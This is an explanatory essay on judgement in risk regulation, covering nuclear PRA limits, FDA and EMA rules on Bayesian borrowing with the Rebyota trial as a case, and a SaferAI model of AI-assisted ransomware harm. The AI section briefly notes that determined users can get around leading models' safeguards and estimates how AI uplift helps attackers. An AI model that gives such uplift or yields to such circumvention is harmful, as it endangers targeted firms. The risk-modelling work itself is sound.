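Suppose a plant needs its shutdown system once a year, and the designer wants the system to fail no more than once in a million years. ONR's limit prevents her from meeting this target with one computer-based system, however many tests the system passes. She could add a hard-wired backup, as engineers did at Sizewell B. If the backup had a pfd of 10⁻² and failed independently, the two systems together would reach a pfd of 10⁻⁶.

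This approach gives an optimistic applicant less room to influence the result, but it produces the pessimistic PRA entries that ONR's consultants warned about.

The limit of 10⁻⁴ is itself a judgement, since no experiment shows that a computer-based system cannot do better. But ONR set the limit in advance and applies it to everyone, so an applicant can predict what ONR will accept. An inspector can also check whether a safety case stays within the limit without deciding how far to trust the applicant's experts.

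### New rules for new reactors

The newest American licensing rule, Part 53, gives PRA a larger role, at least for applicants who choose to use the rule. The NRC published it on 30 March 2026, after Congress asked in a 2019 law for rules suited to new kinds of reactor. Part 53 is open to any technology. The NRC developed the older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, for reactors cooled by ordinary water, according to *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, a summary by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond.

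*NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, describes risk analysis as a central feature of the rule. Applicants must carry out a PRA or another systematic evaluation to help show that the design meets the safety criteria. The rule still requires defence in depth but allows more flexible safety margins. Applicants may use the older licensing routes instead.

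A PRA for a new type of reactor is likely to rely more on judgement than one for an operating plant. The new reactor's pumps may handle molten salt or liquid metal instead of water, so failure rates from existing plants may not apply. There may also be no similar plant whose accidents and near misses analysts could use to correct their list of scenarios. The NRC is still working out how to judge such assessments. In August 2026, it reissued its guidance for reactors not cooled by ordinary water, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), for trial use. It had issued the first trial version in March 2022.

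Part 53 may not remain the newest rule for long. On 23 May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations by late November 2026. The order also calls for definite safety thresholds, backed by data where feasible, so that assessments focus on credible and realistic risks. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* (2026) lists the expanded use of PRA among the features of Part 53 that may indicate what is coming. Data can support a threshold for pump failures or lost grid power, but for a core-damage accident in a reactor that nobody has built, the NRC would again have to decide which risks are credible largely by judgement, as its predecessor did in the 1950s.

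## Bayesian trials of medicines and devices

Medicines regulators can usually get an experiment on the outcome they care about, which nuclear regulators cannot. A company gives a drug to some randomly chosen patients and a placebo to the others, then counts how many in each group get better. Anyone can calculate such a trial's type I error rate, which is how often it would declare success if the drug had no effect. Companies almost always keep this rate at or below 0.025 in conventional trials, according to the FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for industry. The limit is one-sided, so it covers only errors in the drug's favour. If a trial tests several claims, the limit applies to the chance of even one false success.

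Suppose a trial produces an estimate x of a drug's true benefit d, with a standard error of 1. The company may claim success only when x exceeds 1.96, which happens in 2.5% of trials if d is zero. A Bayesian who starts from a flat prior and requires a posterior probability above 0.975 that d is greater than zero would approve the same drugs, because that probability exceeds 0.975 exactly when x exceeds 1.96.

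### How borrowing raises the type I error rate

The two schools part when the prior contains information. Suppose an earlier trial of the same size put the benefit at 2, and the company uses that result as its prior, a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Statisticians call this borrowing, because the analysis of the new trial uses results from outside it. The prior and the new estimate are equally precise, so the posterior mean lies halfway between them, at (2 + x)/2, and the posterior standard deviation is 1/√2, or about 0.71. For the posterior probability of benefit to exceed 0.975, the company needs

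(2 + x)/2 > 1.96 × 0.71, that is, x > 0.77.

A useless drug will produce an estimate above 0.77 in about 22% of trials, nearly nine times the usual limit.

In return, the prior raises the company's chance of a successful trial from 52% to 89% if the true benefit is 2. To reach 89% without the prior, the company would have to enrol about two and a half times as many patients, which may be impossible for a rare disease.

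A Bayesian would reply that a regulator looking at a successful trial wants to know the chance that this drug is useless, whereas the 22% is the share of useless products that pass, as with the valve tests. If the prior is right, the chance that the drug is useless is at most 2.5%, because the company cannot claim success until the posterior probability of benefit exceeds 0.975. The average over all successful trials is only about 0.4%, because in most of them the posterior probability is well above 0.975.

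This reply depends entirely on the prior being right. Companies choose drugs for further trials partly by their early results, and some of those results were lucky. Suppose that among drugs with an earlier result as good as this one, half do nothing and half have a benefit of 2. Then about 20% of the successes under the borrowing rule would be useless drugs, compared with about 5% under the 1.96 rule.

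The dispute is therefore more about who vouches for the prior than about arithmetic. Frank Harrell, a biostatistician at Vanderbilt University who advises the FDA, argues in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* that the Bayesian error rate is acceptable by definition if the analysis uses the reviewer's own prior. This condition is hard to meet because the company usually proposes the prior.

### Three routes to a success criterion

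The FDA issued guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices in 2010 but had none for drugs, as Undark's *Why the FDA Is Embracing Old Math for New Drugs* (2026) recounts. The FDA had never prohibited Bayesian methods in drug trials, but John Scott, a senior official at the agency, told Undark that the industry wanted to know what to expect when it proposed them. The FDA promised a document in 2022, as part of an agreement with the industry on user fees, and published a draft in January 2026.

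In the draft, a Bayesian trial succeeds if

Pr(d > a) > c,

where a is the smallest benefit that counts and c is the probability required. The FDA describes three ways to choose these numbers.

The first is to calibrate them to the type I error rate. For a drug that has to beat a placebo, the company sets a at zero and finds the value of c that keeps the error rate at 0.025. It does this by algebra in simple cases and by simulating thousands of trials in complicated ones. The FDA considers this suitable when the company uses Bayesian methods to run a complex design rather than to bring in outside evidence.

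A trial that can stop early is the usual example. Suppose the company starts from a flat prior and looks at the results halfway through and at the end, claiming success if the posterior probability exceeds 0.975 at either look. A useless drug then has two chances to pass by luck, and the type I error rate rises to about 4%. Raising the threshold c to about 0.985 at both looks brings the rate back to 2.5%. Scott cites the Pfizer and BioNTech vaccine trial of 2020 as a Bayesian trial with several early looks, though he adds that a frequentist design could have done the same job. Harrell rejects the adjustment altogether because, in his view, a posterior probability means the same thing however often anyone looks at the data.

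Calibration makes much less sense when the company borrows from an earlier trial. In the example with the favourable prior, c must be 0.9974 to restore a type I error rate of 0.025. But a posterior probability of 0.9974 again requires x to exceed 1.96, so exactly the same trials succeed as if the company had not borrowed. Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, a commentary on the draft, writes that the exact effect of calibrating a Bayesian rule to a frequentist error rate is unclear and may need further study, but with a fixed normal prior, calibration cancels the prior's effect on which trials succeed.

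The second route is to judge the drug directly by the posterior probability that it works. If that probability is 0.98, there is a 2% probability that the drug doesn't work, and the FDA and the company decide whether that is small enough for the disease in question. The FDA allows this when the prior accurately summarises what was known before the trial, and considers it appropriate for trials that borrow information. The company needs the FDA's agreement that its design does not have to meet a type I error limit.

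In place of that limit, the company reports how the design performs on average over a prior. It might simulate many trials and calculate what share of the successful ones tested a drug with a real benefit. The FDA expects it to repeat this with other plausible priors, including pessimistic ones. The calculation above is a crude version of such a test. It shows why pessimistic priors matter, since the same rule was wrong 0.4% of the time under the company's prior but 20% of the time under the prior in which half the drugs were useless.

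The third route considers the consequences of a mistake. A company might set a above zero, so that the benefit must outweigh the drug's known risks. Or it might use decision theory, assign one loss to approving a useless drug and another to rejecting a useful one, and choose the rule with the lowest expected loss. If approving a useless drug is k times as bad as rejecting a useful one, the regulator should approve when the probability of benefit exceeds k/(k + 1). The customary threshold of 0.975 corresponds to k = 39. For a fatal disease with no treatment, someone might well argue that a wrong approval is only nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, which would lower c to 0.9. The FDA lists the seriousness of the disease and the availability of other treatments as possible considerations, but gives no values for the losses. Osimani and colleagues found the same reasoning in German drug law,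 where it applies to withdrawing a drug from the market rather than approving it.

### Which priors the FDA will consider

The FDA divides priors by how much outside information they use. Noninformative priors use none, and minimally informative ones use only general facts, such as how large a change in blood pressure could plausibly be. The agency does not favour any one formula, and it warns companies that a prior that looks neutral on one scale may not be neutral on another. In many trials, the data will have far more influence on the results than such a prior. But when the data provide little information about a quantity, a supposedly neutral prior can put weight on values known to be unlikely.

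A skeptical prior expresses doubt that the benefit is large. The FDA suggests using one when several closely related drugs have failed, or when a new drug is likely to offer only a small improvement on an existing one. With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1, the trial in the example would need an estimate above 2.77 to pass, and a drug with no effect would pass about 0.3% of the time. Companies have little reason to propose a skeptical prior themselves, and the FDA acknowledges that such priors have not been standard practice.

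Informative priors need the most justification. Companies have proposed them mainly for children's medicines and rare diseases, where a full-sized trial may be impracticable. The FDA asks a company to explain why it needs to borrow outside information and why that information is relevant. The company must consider whether the earlier patients resembled the new ones, whether doctors measured the same outcome, and whether treatment has changed since. Randomised comparisons are better sources than past patients with no control group. The FDA normally prefers records for each patient, so that its reviewers can check these things themselves.

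The company must also review all the relevant evidence, including evidence that the drug doesn't work, and describe any source it left out. Otherwise, a company that had run three early trials could base its prior on the best one and not mention the other two, which is the most obvious way to abuse a prior.

In their applications to the FDA, the makers of the diabetes drugs empagliflozin and linagliptin borrowed results from adults for supporting analyses of trials in children with type 2 diabetes. The disease progresses differently in children, but FDA reviewers concluded that the underlying biology was similar enough to justify borrowing. This judgement of relevance is a medical one, but other specialists can examine it against the published science.

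### Discounting the earlier trial

Even relevant evidence may deserve less than full weight. In the example, the prior by itself gives a 97.7% probability of benefit, so it meets the 0.975 criterion before the first patient enrols. The FDA warns of this problem in trials of children, where adult results given full weight would often meet the criterion alone and overwhelm the results of the children's trial. The agency's usual remedy is to keep the prior centred on the adult benefit but make it wider.

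One simple method, the power prior, counts each earlier patient as a fixed fraction of a new one. The table shows this method applied to the example.

| Weight of each earlier patient | Estimate needed for success | Type I error rate | Chance of success if the benefit is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 | 2.5% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 1.69 | 4.5% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 8.1% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.77 | 22% | 89% |

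Any weight above zero that gives the company extra successes also gives it extra errors. The right row can't be determined by mathematics alone either. The FDA allows a company to use formal expert elicitation to help decide how much to borrow, if it consults the agency first and fixes the procedure in advance.

Another drawback of a fixed weight is that it stays the same when the new trial contradicts the old one, a situation the FDA calls prior-data conflict. Dynamic methods borrow less as the two trials' results diverge. In a mixture prior, for instance, the company combines an informative curve based on the earlier trial with a very broad one and gives each a starting weight. Bayes' theorem then shifts the weight towards whichever curve predicted the new data better.

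Suppose the company gives half the weight to the earlier result and half to a broad curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. If the new estimate is 2, the same as in the earlier trial, the weight on the earlier result rises to 88%. It falls to 12% if the new estimate is −2, so the company borrows very little from the earlier trial. But if the new estimate is zero, the weight still rises, to 72%, because the broad curve covers such a wide range that it makes an estimate of zero even less likely than the earlier result does. The type I error rate of this design is about 11%, which is half the rate with full borrowing but more than four times the usual limit.

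In a 2007 paper on reviewing Bayesian device trials, Gene Pennello and Laura Thompson proposed measuring how much a prior contributes by the increase in type I error. The FDA now recommends against this and gives two arguments. The first is that it is "philosophically inconsistent" to judge a prior that assumes a benefit by what happens when there is none. The second is that dynamic methods borrow less when the estimate is close to zero. The second argument is sound for a well-designed dynamic method, but the mixture prior shows that a company can't take it for granted. The first is harder for a regulator to accept, because the trial is supposed to settle whether the drug has a benefit, and a reviewer who doubts the prior will want to know what happens if the drug has none.

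The FDA asks for that information in another way. Companies must simulate the design across a wide range of true effects, including no effect, and discuss what happens when the prior and the data conflict. To measure the prior's influence, the agency prefers the effective sample size, which is the number of patients the prior is worth. In the example with full borrowing, that number equals the trial's own sample size.

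Companies must also plan sensitivity analyses, which repeat the calculation with other reasonable priors. Suppose the new trial gives an estimate of 1.5, which on its own falls short of 1.96. If each earlier patient counts as half a new one, the posterior probability of benefit is 0.979 and the trial succeeds, but at a quarter it is 0.963 and the trial fails. The trial succeeds if the weight is above about 0.42, so a reviewer has to decide only whether the earlier patients deserve more than that. This is easier than finding the one correct weight, but it is still a matter of opinion.

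It also shows why the FDA insists on prespecification. A company that chose the weight after seeing the estimate of 1.5 could pick one half and defend that choice convincingly. The agency therefore wants the prior, the rules for choosing its sources and the success criterion in the protocol before the trial begins. It adds that companies may sometimes be wise to fix the method of borrowing before they know the results of the trials they will borrow from. After the trial, the company must report the results under other degrees of borrowing and supply its computer code, including the random seeds for its simulations, so that reviewers can reproduce the calculation.

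### Rebyota

Rebyota is a preparation of bacteria from donated human stool, which doctors give as an enema to stop infections with the gut bacterium *Clostridioides difficile* from coming back. Its maker, Rebiotix, originally planned two placebo-controlled Phase 3 trials, the large trials that companies run to support approval, with about 300 patients in each. According to a briefing document the FDA (2022) wrote for its outside advisers, the plan changed after the agency proposed in 2013 to let doctors give stool transplants for these infections without the usual permission for an experimental drug. Rebiotix reported that this made it hard to recruit for its first Phase 3 trial, and it expected the same for a second. It proposed to run only one and borrow data from a smaller Phase 2 trial it had already finished.

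That earlier trial had not shown that the product worked. Of the patients assigned to a single dose, 25 of 44 stayed free of infection for eight weeks, compared with 19 of 44 on placebo. A difference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five. The Phase 3 trial also favored the product, but by a smaller margin. In its main analysis, 126 of 177 treated patients succeeded (71.2%), compared with 53 of 85 on placebo (62.4%), a difference of 8.8 percentage points. Using the usual normal approximation, the probability of benefit based on that trial alone is about 0.92, well short of 0.975.

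The FDA and Rebiotix had agreed on two thresholds for the posterior probability. According to Adewuni and Gao (2022), in *FDA Review of Effectiveness and Safety*, a value above 0.9993 could substitute for two successful Phase 3 trials, and one above 0.9750 would count as success in a single trial. The agency chose these thresholds to correspond to one-sided type I error rates of 0.00125 and 0.025, allowing for two early looks at the data. Those rates apply to a trial that borrows no data from earlier ones. The company borrowed from a favourable earlier trial, which gave an ineffective product a higher chance of passing.

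With the Phase 2 results included, the model estimated success rates of 70.6% with Rebyota and 57.5% with placebo. The difference was 13.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 24.0, and the posterior probability of benefit was 0.991. Rebyota therefore met the lower threshold but not the higher one.

The FDA gives no fixed discount for the Phase 2 patients, because the amount of borrowing depended on how similar the two trials' results were. The simple calculation in the table gives an idea of that amount. It treats the Phase 2 patients as if Rebiotix had used a fixed weight, pools the counts in each group and applies the normal approximation. The FDA's Phase 2 figures, aligned with the Phase 3 trial's rules on whom to count, are 25 successes in 39 treated patients and 19 in 43 on placebo.

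| Weight of each Phase 2 patient | Difference in success rates | Probability of benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8 points | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 points | 0.960 |
| 0.43 | 11.5 points | 0.975 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 points | 0.991 |
| 1 | 13.7 points | 0.994 |

The published result is close to what Rebiotix would have got by counting each earlier patient as about 0.8 of a new one. By the same rough method, the product passes only if each earlier patient counts as more than about 0.43 of a new one.

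Nearly all of the increase in the estimated benefit came from the placebo group. Borrowing lowered the treated patients' success rate by only half a percentage point, but it lowered the placebo rate by almost five, from 62.4% to 57.5%. In the Phase 2 trial only 44% of placebo patients had stayed well, about two standard errors below the Phase 3 figure. A plausible reason for this gap is that patients generally needed at least two recurrences to enter the Phase 2 trial but only one to enter Phase 3, and each recurrence makes another more likely. If the earlier placebo patients were sicker, their results were a weaker guide to how the Phase 3 patients would have done without treatment.

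The FDA judged the trials similar enough in design, patients and dosing to combine, and accepted a dynamic model because they were not identical. The Phase 2 trial was randomised, so its treated patients had met the same entry conditions as its placebo patients. Rebiotix had little scope to pick a flattering source, because this was the only other placebo-controlled trial of the product, but it already had the Phase 2 results when it proposed to borrow them.

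The analysis that gave 0.991 also differed slightly from the original plan. During its review, the FDA asked Rebiotix to align the two trials' definitions of who counted as a patient. The planned analysis, which used a preliminary version of the Phase 2 data, had given 0.986. Both figures lead to the same conclusion, but the change would have been awkward if the result had been closer to the threshold.

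The choice of a, the smallest benefit that counts, mattered more. Adewuni and Gao report a posterior probability of 0.978 that the benefit exceeds two percentage points, 0.930 that it exceeds five and 0.715 that it exceeds ten. If the FDA had required a 97.5% probability that the benefit was at least five points, Rebyota would have failed.

The agency's advisory committee voted 13 to 4 that the data supported effectiveness. According to the FDA, members noted that the benefit was modest but thought it could still matter to patients for whom other treatments had failed. The FDA also recorded that some members doubted the statistical robustness of the Phase 3 result. The FDA approved the product later in 2022, and its draft guidance presents the trial as an example of borrowing from previous research.

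A sceptic can reconstruct most of this argument from published counts. If she disputes the weight, she can recalculate the answer with a different one and see where it changes. Nobody could do that with the Reactor Safety Study's estimate for the control rods, which was not based on an earlier trial.

### Objections and the draft's status

Several specialists in trial design told Undark that they welcomed the draft. Sander Greenland, a widely cited medical statistician and emeritus professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, did not welcome it. He once taught a workshop on Bayesian methods at the FDA but has since come to distrust how people use them. One of his slides reads, "Bayesian statistics is wonderful, until other people start doing it."

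Greenland particularly objects to priors that researchers describe as "weakly informative", a term with no standard definition. He says he has reviewed studies in which such a prior in fact pushed the result strongly towards one outcome. The FDA's rules would catch some of this, because a company has to state how many patients its prior is worth and show the result without it. A prior worth 80 patients in a trial of 100 would be obvious, whatever the company called it. Greenland concedes that an agency could impose safeguards, but he points out that the FDA has a record of making exceptions to its own guidelines. The draft leaves plenty of room for exceptions, because it is not binding, even when final, and the degree of borrowing is to be settled case by case.

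The FDA took comments on the draft until 13 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials*. *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods*, published in the trade newsletter Clinical Leader on 5 June 2026, still described it as a draft.

### The European Medicines Agency

European regulators are at an earlier stage. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), which its committee on human medicines adopted for consultation on 19 January, mostly lists questions. International guidance from 1998 already allows Bayesian methods where the reasons for using them are clear and the conclusions are robust enough. Companies have since sent the agency a growing number of proposals to borrow outside data, and the agency admits that its position on when it would accept such borrowing in a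 confirmatory trial is unclear.

The European agency asks how to deal with the lack of control over the type I error rate when a company borrows information, what other error rates might be acceptable, and what a company would have to show to justify them. The FDA has given at least a provisional answer, which is to drop the limit on the type I error rate by agreement and judge the design by how often its conclusions would be correct under a range of priors. The European agency has not committed itself to any answer. It treats the loss of control as a problem to solve, whereas the FDA considers the type I error rate a poor measure for a trial that borrows.

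Much of the rest overlaps with the American draft, including how to justify a prior, how much weight it carries and what to do when it conflicts with the data. The European agency also suggests analyses to find the tipping point, the prior at which a trial stops succeeding, and it raises the question of how borrowed data affect later research. For example, a review of all the evidence that combined Rebyota's Phase 2 and Phase 3 results would count the Phase 2 patients twice, once directly and once through the prior.

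The European consultation closed on 30 April 2026. The agency plans to publish a draft reflection paper in September 2027 and the final version in June 2028. Until then, a company that wants to sell a drug in both the United States and Europe could agree with the FDA on a trial without a type I error limit and still not know whether European regulators would accept it.

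## Risk models for advanced AI

A drug trial measures the outcome that the regulator cares about. An AI developer can measure how many test problems a model solves, but the harm happens outside the test, for instance when a criminal uses the model to break into a company. Estimating the probability of such harm from a test score relies mostly on judgement.

Developers usually manage risk by setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a new model crosses them, and adding safeguards if it does. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation concerned with AI risk management, object that a capability is only the source of a risk. A capability threshold doesn't show how much harm to expect, or how much of it a safeguard prevents. They want analysts to estimate the harm itself, in units such as dollars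 per year.

Nuclear engineers could break a reactor down into parts with known failure rates, such as pumps and valves, but developers don't build an AI model from parts that anyone can test separately. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026), a report on a workshop with 22 experts, adds that probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) works when engineers can identify most of the ways a system may fail. A general-purpose model has too many uses for that, and there are few recorded harms from which to correct a list of possible failures.

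AI systems also change faster than a safety record can build up. In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of about 40 hacking exercises. By October 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving 55% of the tasks Anthropic had tried, so a clean record for GPT-4o would be poor evidence about the newer model's safety.

### A ransomware attack without AI

Murray and colleagues first choose a scenario, defined by who attacks, whom they attack and how. They divide its risk into factors and estimate each one as if the attackers had no useful AI. Then they pick measurable indicators of AI capability, ask experts how each factor would change as these indicators rise, and combine the answers into a probability distribution for yearly harm.

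*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In one, a criminal group of about ten experienced people attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The group gets in through a flaw in a firm's public web application, copies confidential files, encrypts the firm's systems and demands a ransom.

The analysts split the attack into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so they multiply the chances of the steps, each on the assumption that the previous one worked. The result is 6.4%. With ten such groups, each making 200 attempts a year, and a cost of about $0.8 million per successful attack, the yearly harm is

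10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million.

This baseline contains more data than the later stages, but the analysts had to interpret nearly all of it. For example, one source reported that only 17% of small businesses encrypt their data. Based on this and a general picture of weak defences, the analysts estimated a 90% chance that an intruder can collect usable files.

The analysts extrapolated further to estimate ransoms. The security company Sophos had reported an average payment of $106,000 for firms with similar revenue. The analysts multiplied this by about five, the ratio of the mean to the median ransom demand in an earlier Sophos survey, to get a mean payment of $550,000. They assumed that 30% of victims pay, which gives an expected ransom of $165,000 per successful attack. If $106,000 was already the mean, the expected ransom is only $32,000. The total harm would fall by only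 a sixth, though, because four fifths of it is the cost of recovering from an attack, which they put at $650,000.

Murray and colleagues checked the baseline against criminals' income. In the baseline, ten groups would collect about $20 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to the roughly 3,000 people the analysts believe work in this trade gives $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that victims worldwide reportedly paid in 2024. The comparison doesn't check recovery costs, and it would give the same result for 200 attempts with a 6.4% success rate as for 400 attempts with a 3.2% success rate.

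Murray and colleagues also asked a cybersecurity expert to review twelve probabilities, three of which they had deliberately falsified. He objected to all three, which they take as a sign that the review process works. But a reviewer who notices only 37% of such errors would still catch all three about one time in twenty, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the reviewer would miss most errors.

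### From a test score to an attacker's chances

The next step connects what an AI model can do in a test to what a criminal could do with it. The analysts used two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a collection of real software flaws from programmes that pay people for finding them. For each factor, the analysts asked experts to imagine a model that could solve a certain task and every easier one, and to estimate the factor if attackers had full use of that model.

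This question requires the tasks to be ordered by difficulty. BountyBench doesn't order its 47 tasks, so the analysts had a language model rank them in four different ways, merged the four lists and asked a cybersecurity expert to rank some of the tasks as a check. They then used the merged list to place real AI systems. The best system they knew of, an OpenAI coding agent, had solved five tasks, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the analysts treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

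The agent had solved only two of the first 14 tasks in the ranking, along with three that the ranking implied were far too difficult for it. Either this ranking is a poor guide to which tasks are difficult for AI, or no single ranking can capture that. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is imperfect and that different models may solve tasks in different orders. The experts' estimates therefore describe a hypothetical system that solves the same number of tasks as the real one, but a different set of tasks.

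The human experts worked with only five tasks from each benchmark, so the analysts had to round the agent's level down again. They chose a task ranked 13th in their text but 16th in their table. If the table is right, the task lies above the cutoff, and by their own rule they should have used one ranked third. The gap was larger on Cybench, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's score corresponded to a task that the fastest human team had solved in 45 minutes, but the nearest easier task the experts had considered took 11 minutes. The experts' estimates for "current" AI may therefore describe a considerably weaker system.

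Readers can find these problems because the researchers published the ranking, the scores and the arithmetic. The experts' inference from a solved task to a successful crime is much harder to check, because no data connect the two.

The benchmarks don't cover some of the steps. The researchers found neither benchmark ideal for the step of moving from one computer to another inside a firm's network. They used Cybench to estimate how AI would affect ransom negotiations because it includes cryptography tasks, and the quality of the encryption may influence what a victim pays. But they acknowledge that the size of the ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. The experts also noticed the mismatch when they discussed how attackers get into a network. They thought a task about a web server flaw might indicate more help for attackers than harder but less applicable tasks.

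### Nine people and five personas

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. Each had to make about 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, a level of confidence and reasons for each. The experts discussed their answers in sessions moderated by experienced forecasters and then revised them. Unlike in Cooke's method, the researchers did not score the experts on questions with known answers, and they weighted each expert's estimates equally.

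Some of the answers suggest that scoring would have been worthwhile. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The researchers did check whether experts whose best guesses were further from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. It measures how well an expert allows for disagreement, but as Murray and colleagues point out, the whole group may be far from the truth.

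Because this took so long, the researchers used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary specialists and had it make an estimate as each one. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, so their results can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities for individual steps were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of how much AI would increase total harm was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

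The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. Their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because all five were the same language model with different instructions. Regulators also want independent estimates, and here an AI company's product was used to estimate the harm that AI products would cause. The researchers don't work for that company, though, and a regulator could repeat the exercise with a competitor's model to see whether the answers change.

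In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware against large companies, the simulated experts' estimates implied that AI available in 2025 would reduce the harm. The stated reason was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second cause in the estimated ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetric than the baseline's. Cutting off the long upper tail lowers the mean, even without any judgment that attackers have become less dangerous.

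### A range of two hundred to one

To combine the estimates, the researchers represent each scenario as a Bayesian network. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from the distributions fitted to that expert's answers, and multiplies the values. It repeats this 100,000 times. The table shows the results for the ransomware scenario with late-2025 AI, based on the simulated experts' answers.

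| Factor | Baseline without AI | Most likely value with AI | 5th to 95th percentile with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 4 to 58 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 71 to 588 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% to 15% |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $0.65 million | $0.70 million | $0.28 million to $1.8 million |
| Total harm per year | $102 million | $103 million | $8.8 million to $1.75 billion |

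The two middle columns are not comparable, although they seem to show that AI makes an attack four times less likely to succeed and leaves the total harm unchanged. The baseline is the product of best guesses, while the figures with AI are the peaks of simulated distributions. Several steps have ranges that extend far below their best guess. For example, the most likely value for getting into the network is 66%, but the 5th percentile is 18%. In most draws at least one step comes out low, which makes the whole product small.

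A fairer comparison is to multiply the most likely values in both cases. With AI, the individual steps then have a combined success rate of about 11%, and the total harm is roughly $260 million a year, about two and a half times the baseline. Most of the increase comes from the higher chance of success.

The range matters more than either central figure. The 95th percentile is about 200 times the 5th, compared with 25 times in the Reactor Safety Study, whose range reviewers considered far too narrow. Murray and colleagues hope that such models will support statements like "we can be 90% confident that the expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion". This model can confidently support the statement that harm from such attacks exceeds $8.8 million a year, but that would be of little use to a regulator.

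A limit on expected harm would raise the same difficulty as the NRC's limits on core damage. If the uncertainty follows a log-normal curve through the two percentiles, the median is about $124 million and the mean about $450 million. If the limit were $200 million, an AI developer would want to report the median and a cautious regulator would want the mean. The human experts' results are even more skewed. Their mean is above the 75th percentile, so a minority of very high values largely determines it, much as one seismologist determined Livermore's estimates of earthquake hazard.

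### What the range leaves out

The range is wide, but it covers only the experts' uncertainty about the average value of each factor. It leaves out rare attacks that do far more damage than the rest. The researchers' probability distributions for costs have a fixed maximum, which prevents absurd values but also gives larger losses zero probability. If one successful attack in 500 spread to the firm's customers and cost $400 million, it would add $0.8 million to the average cost of a successful attack and double the total harm. With 128 successful attacks a year, one like this would occur about every four years, so the two or three years of data behind the baseline could easily contain none. Murray and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend modelling extreme losses separately.

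The factors may also influence one another. If AI makes attacks more likely to succeed, more criminals may attempt them. Suppose two cases are equally likely: AI helps little, and ten groups attack with a 6% success rate, or it helps a lot, and 30 groups attack with a 20% success rate. Averaging each factor first gives 20 groups and 13%, which multiply to 2.6. Multiplying within each case and then averaging gives 3.3, or 27% more. Picking one expert at a time captures part of this effect, because an expert who expects many attackers may also expect more success. It misses the link between the two within a single expert's uncertainty.

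Accounting for other omitted factors would lower the estimate. The researchers assume that defenders don't improve their security in response, and that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI model. They justify the second assumption on the grounds that determined users can still get around leading models' safeguards. If safeguards worked nine times out of ten, the extra harm in the comparison of best guesses would fall from about $156 million to $16 million. The estimate may therefore depend as much on the strength of a company's safeguards as on anything the experts judged.

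An analyst could avoid some of these problems by asking experts to estimate the yearly harm directly, so that the experts could allow for criminals' incentives and defenders' reactions however they thought right. Murray and colleagues accept that breaking a question down can exclude possibilities an expert would have considered implicitly. A detailed model shows which step matters most and where people disagree, but it can also hide disagreement about its structure. If two experts agree on every step and still expect very different totals, they disagree about how the steps fit together. The published range leaves out that disagreement because it is calculated as if the analysts' chosen structure were correct.

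### Could real attacks correct the model?

The ransomware model would be easier to test than a reactor's probabilistic risk assessment, because the events it predicts are common. The baseline implies 128 successful attacks a year, and the best guesses of AI's effect imply about 280. Chance alone would move the baseline figure by only about 11 in a typical year, so a complete count would be enough to tell the two predictions apart within a year.

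Nobody has a complete count of attacks. Victims often keep them quiet to protect their reputations, and criminals rarely disclose their failures. An investigator would also have to know how large the criminal group was and whether it had used AI. Total losses are easier to find but fluctuate too much to be a reliable measure. Sophos reports that the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack almost halved between 2024 and 2025. That drop could hide an increase in the number of attacks. Murray and colleagues say that if a model predicted a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appeared, the analysts would have to review their estimates. A predicted rise of two and a half times would be much harder to refute.

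Some proponents of Bayesian risk models consider even a wrong number more useful than a statement that AI will increase cybercrime "significantly", because critics can try to disprove a number. This is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker reason to rely on them before anyone has compared them with real attacks.

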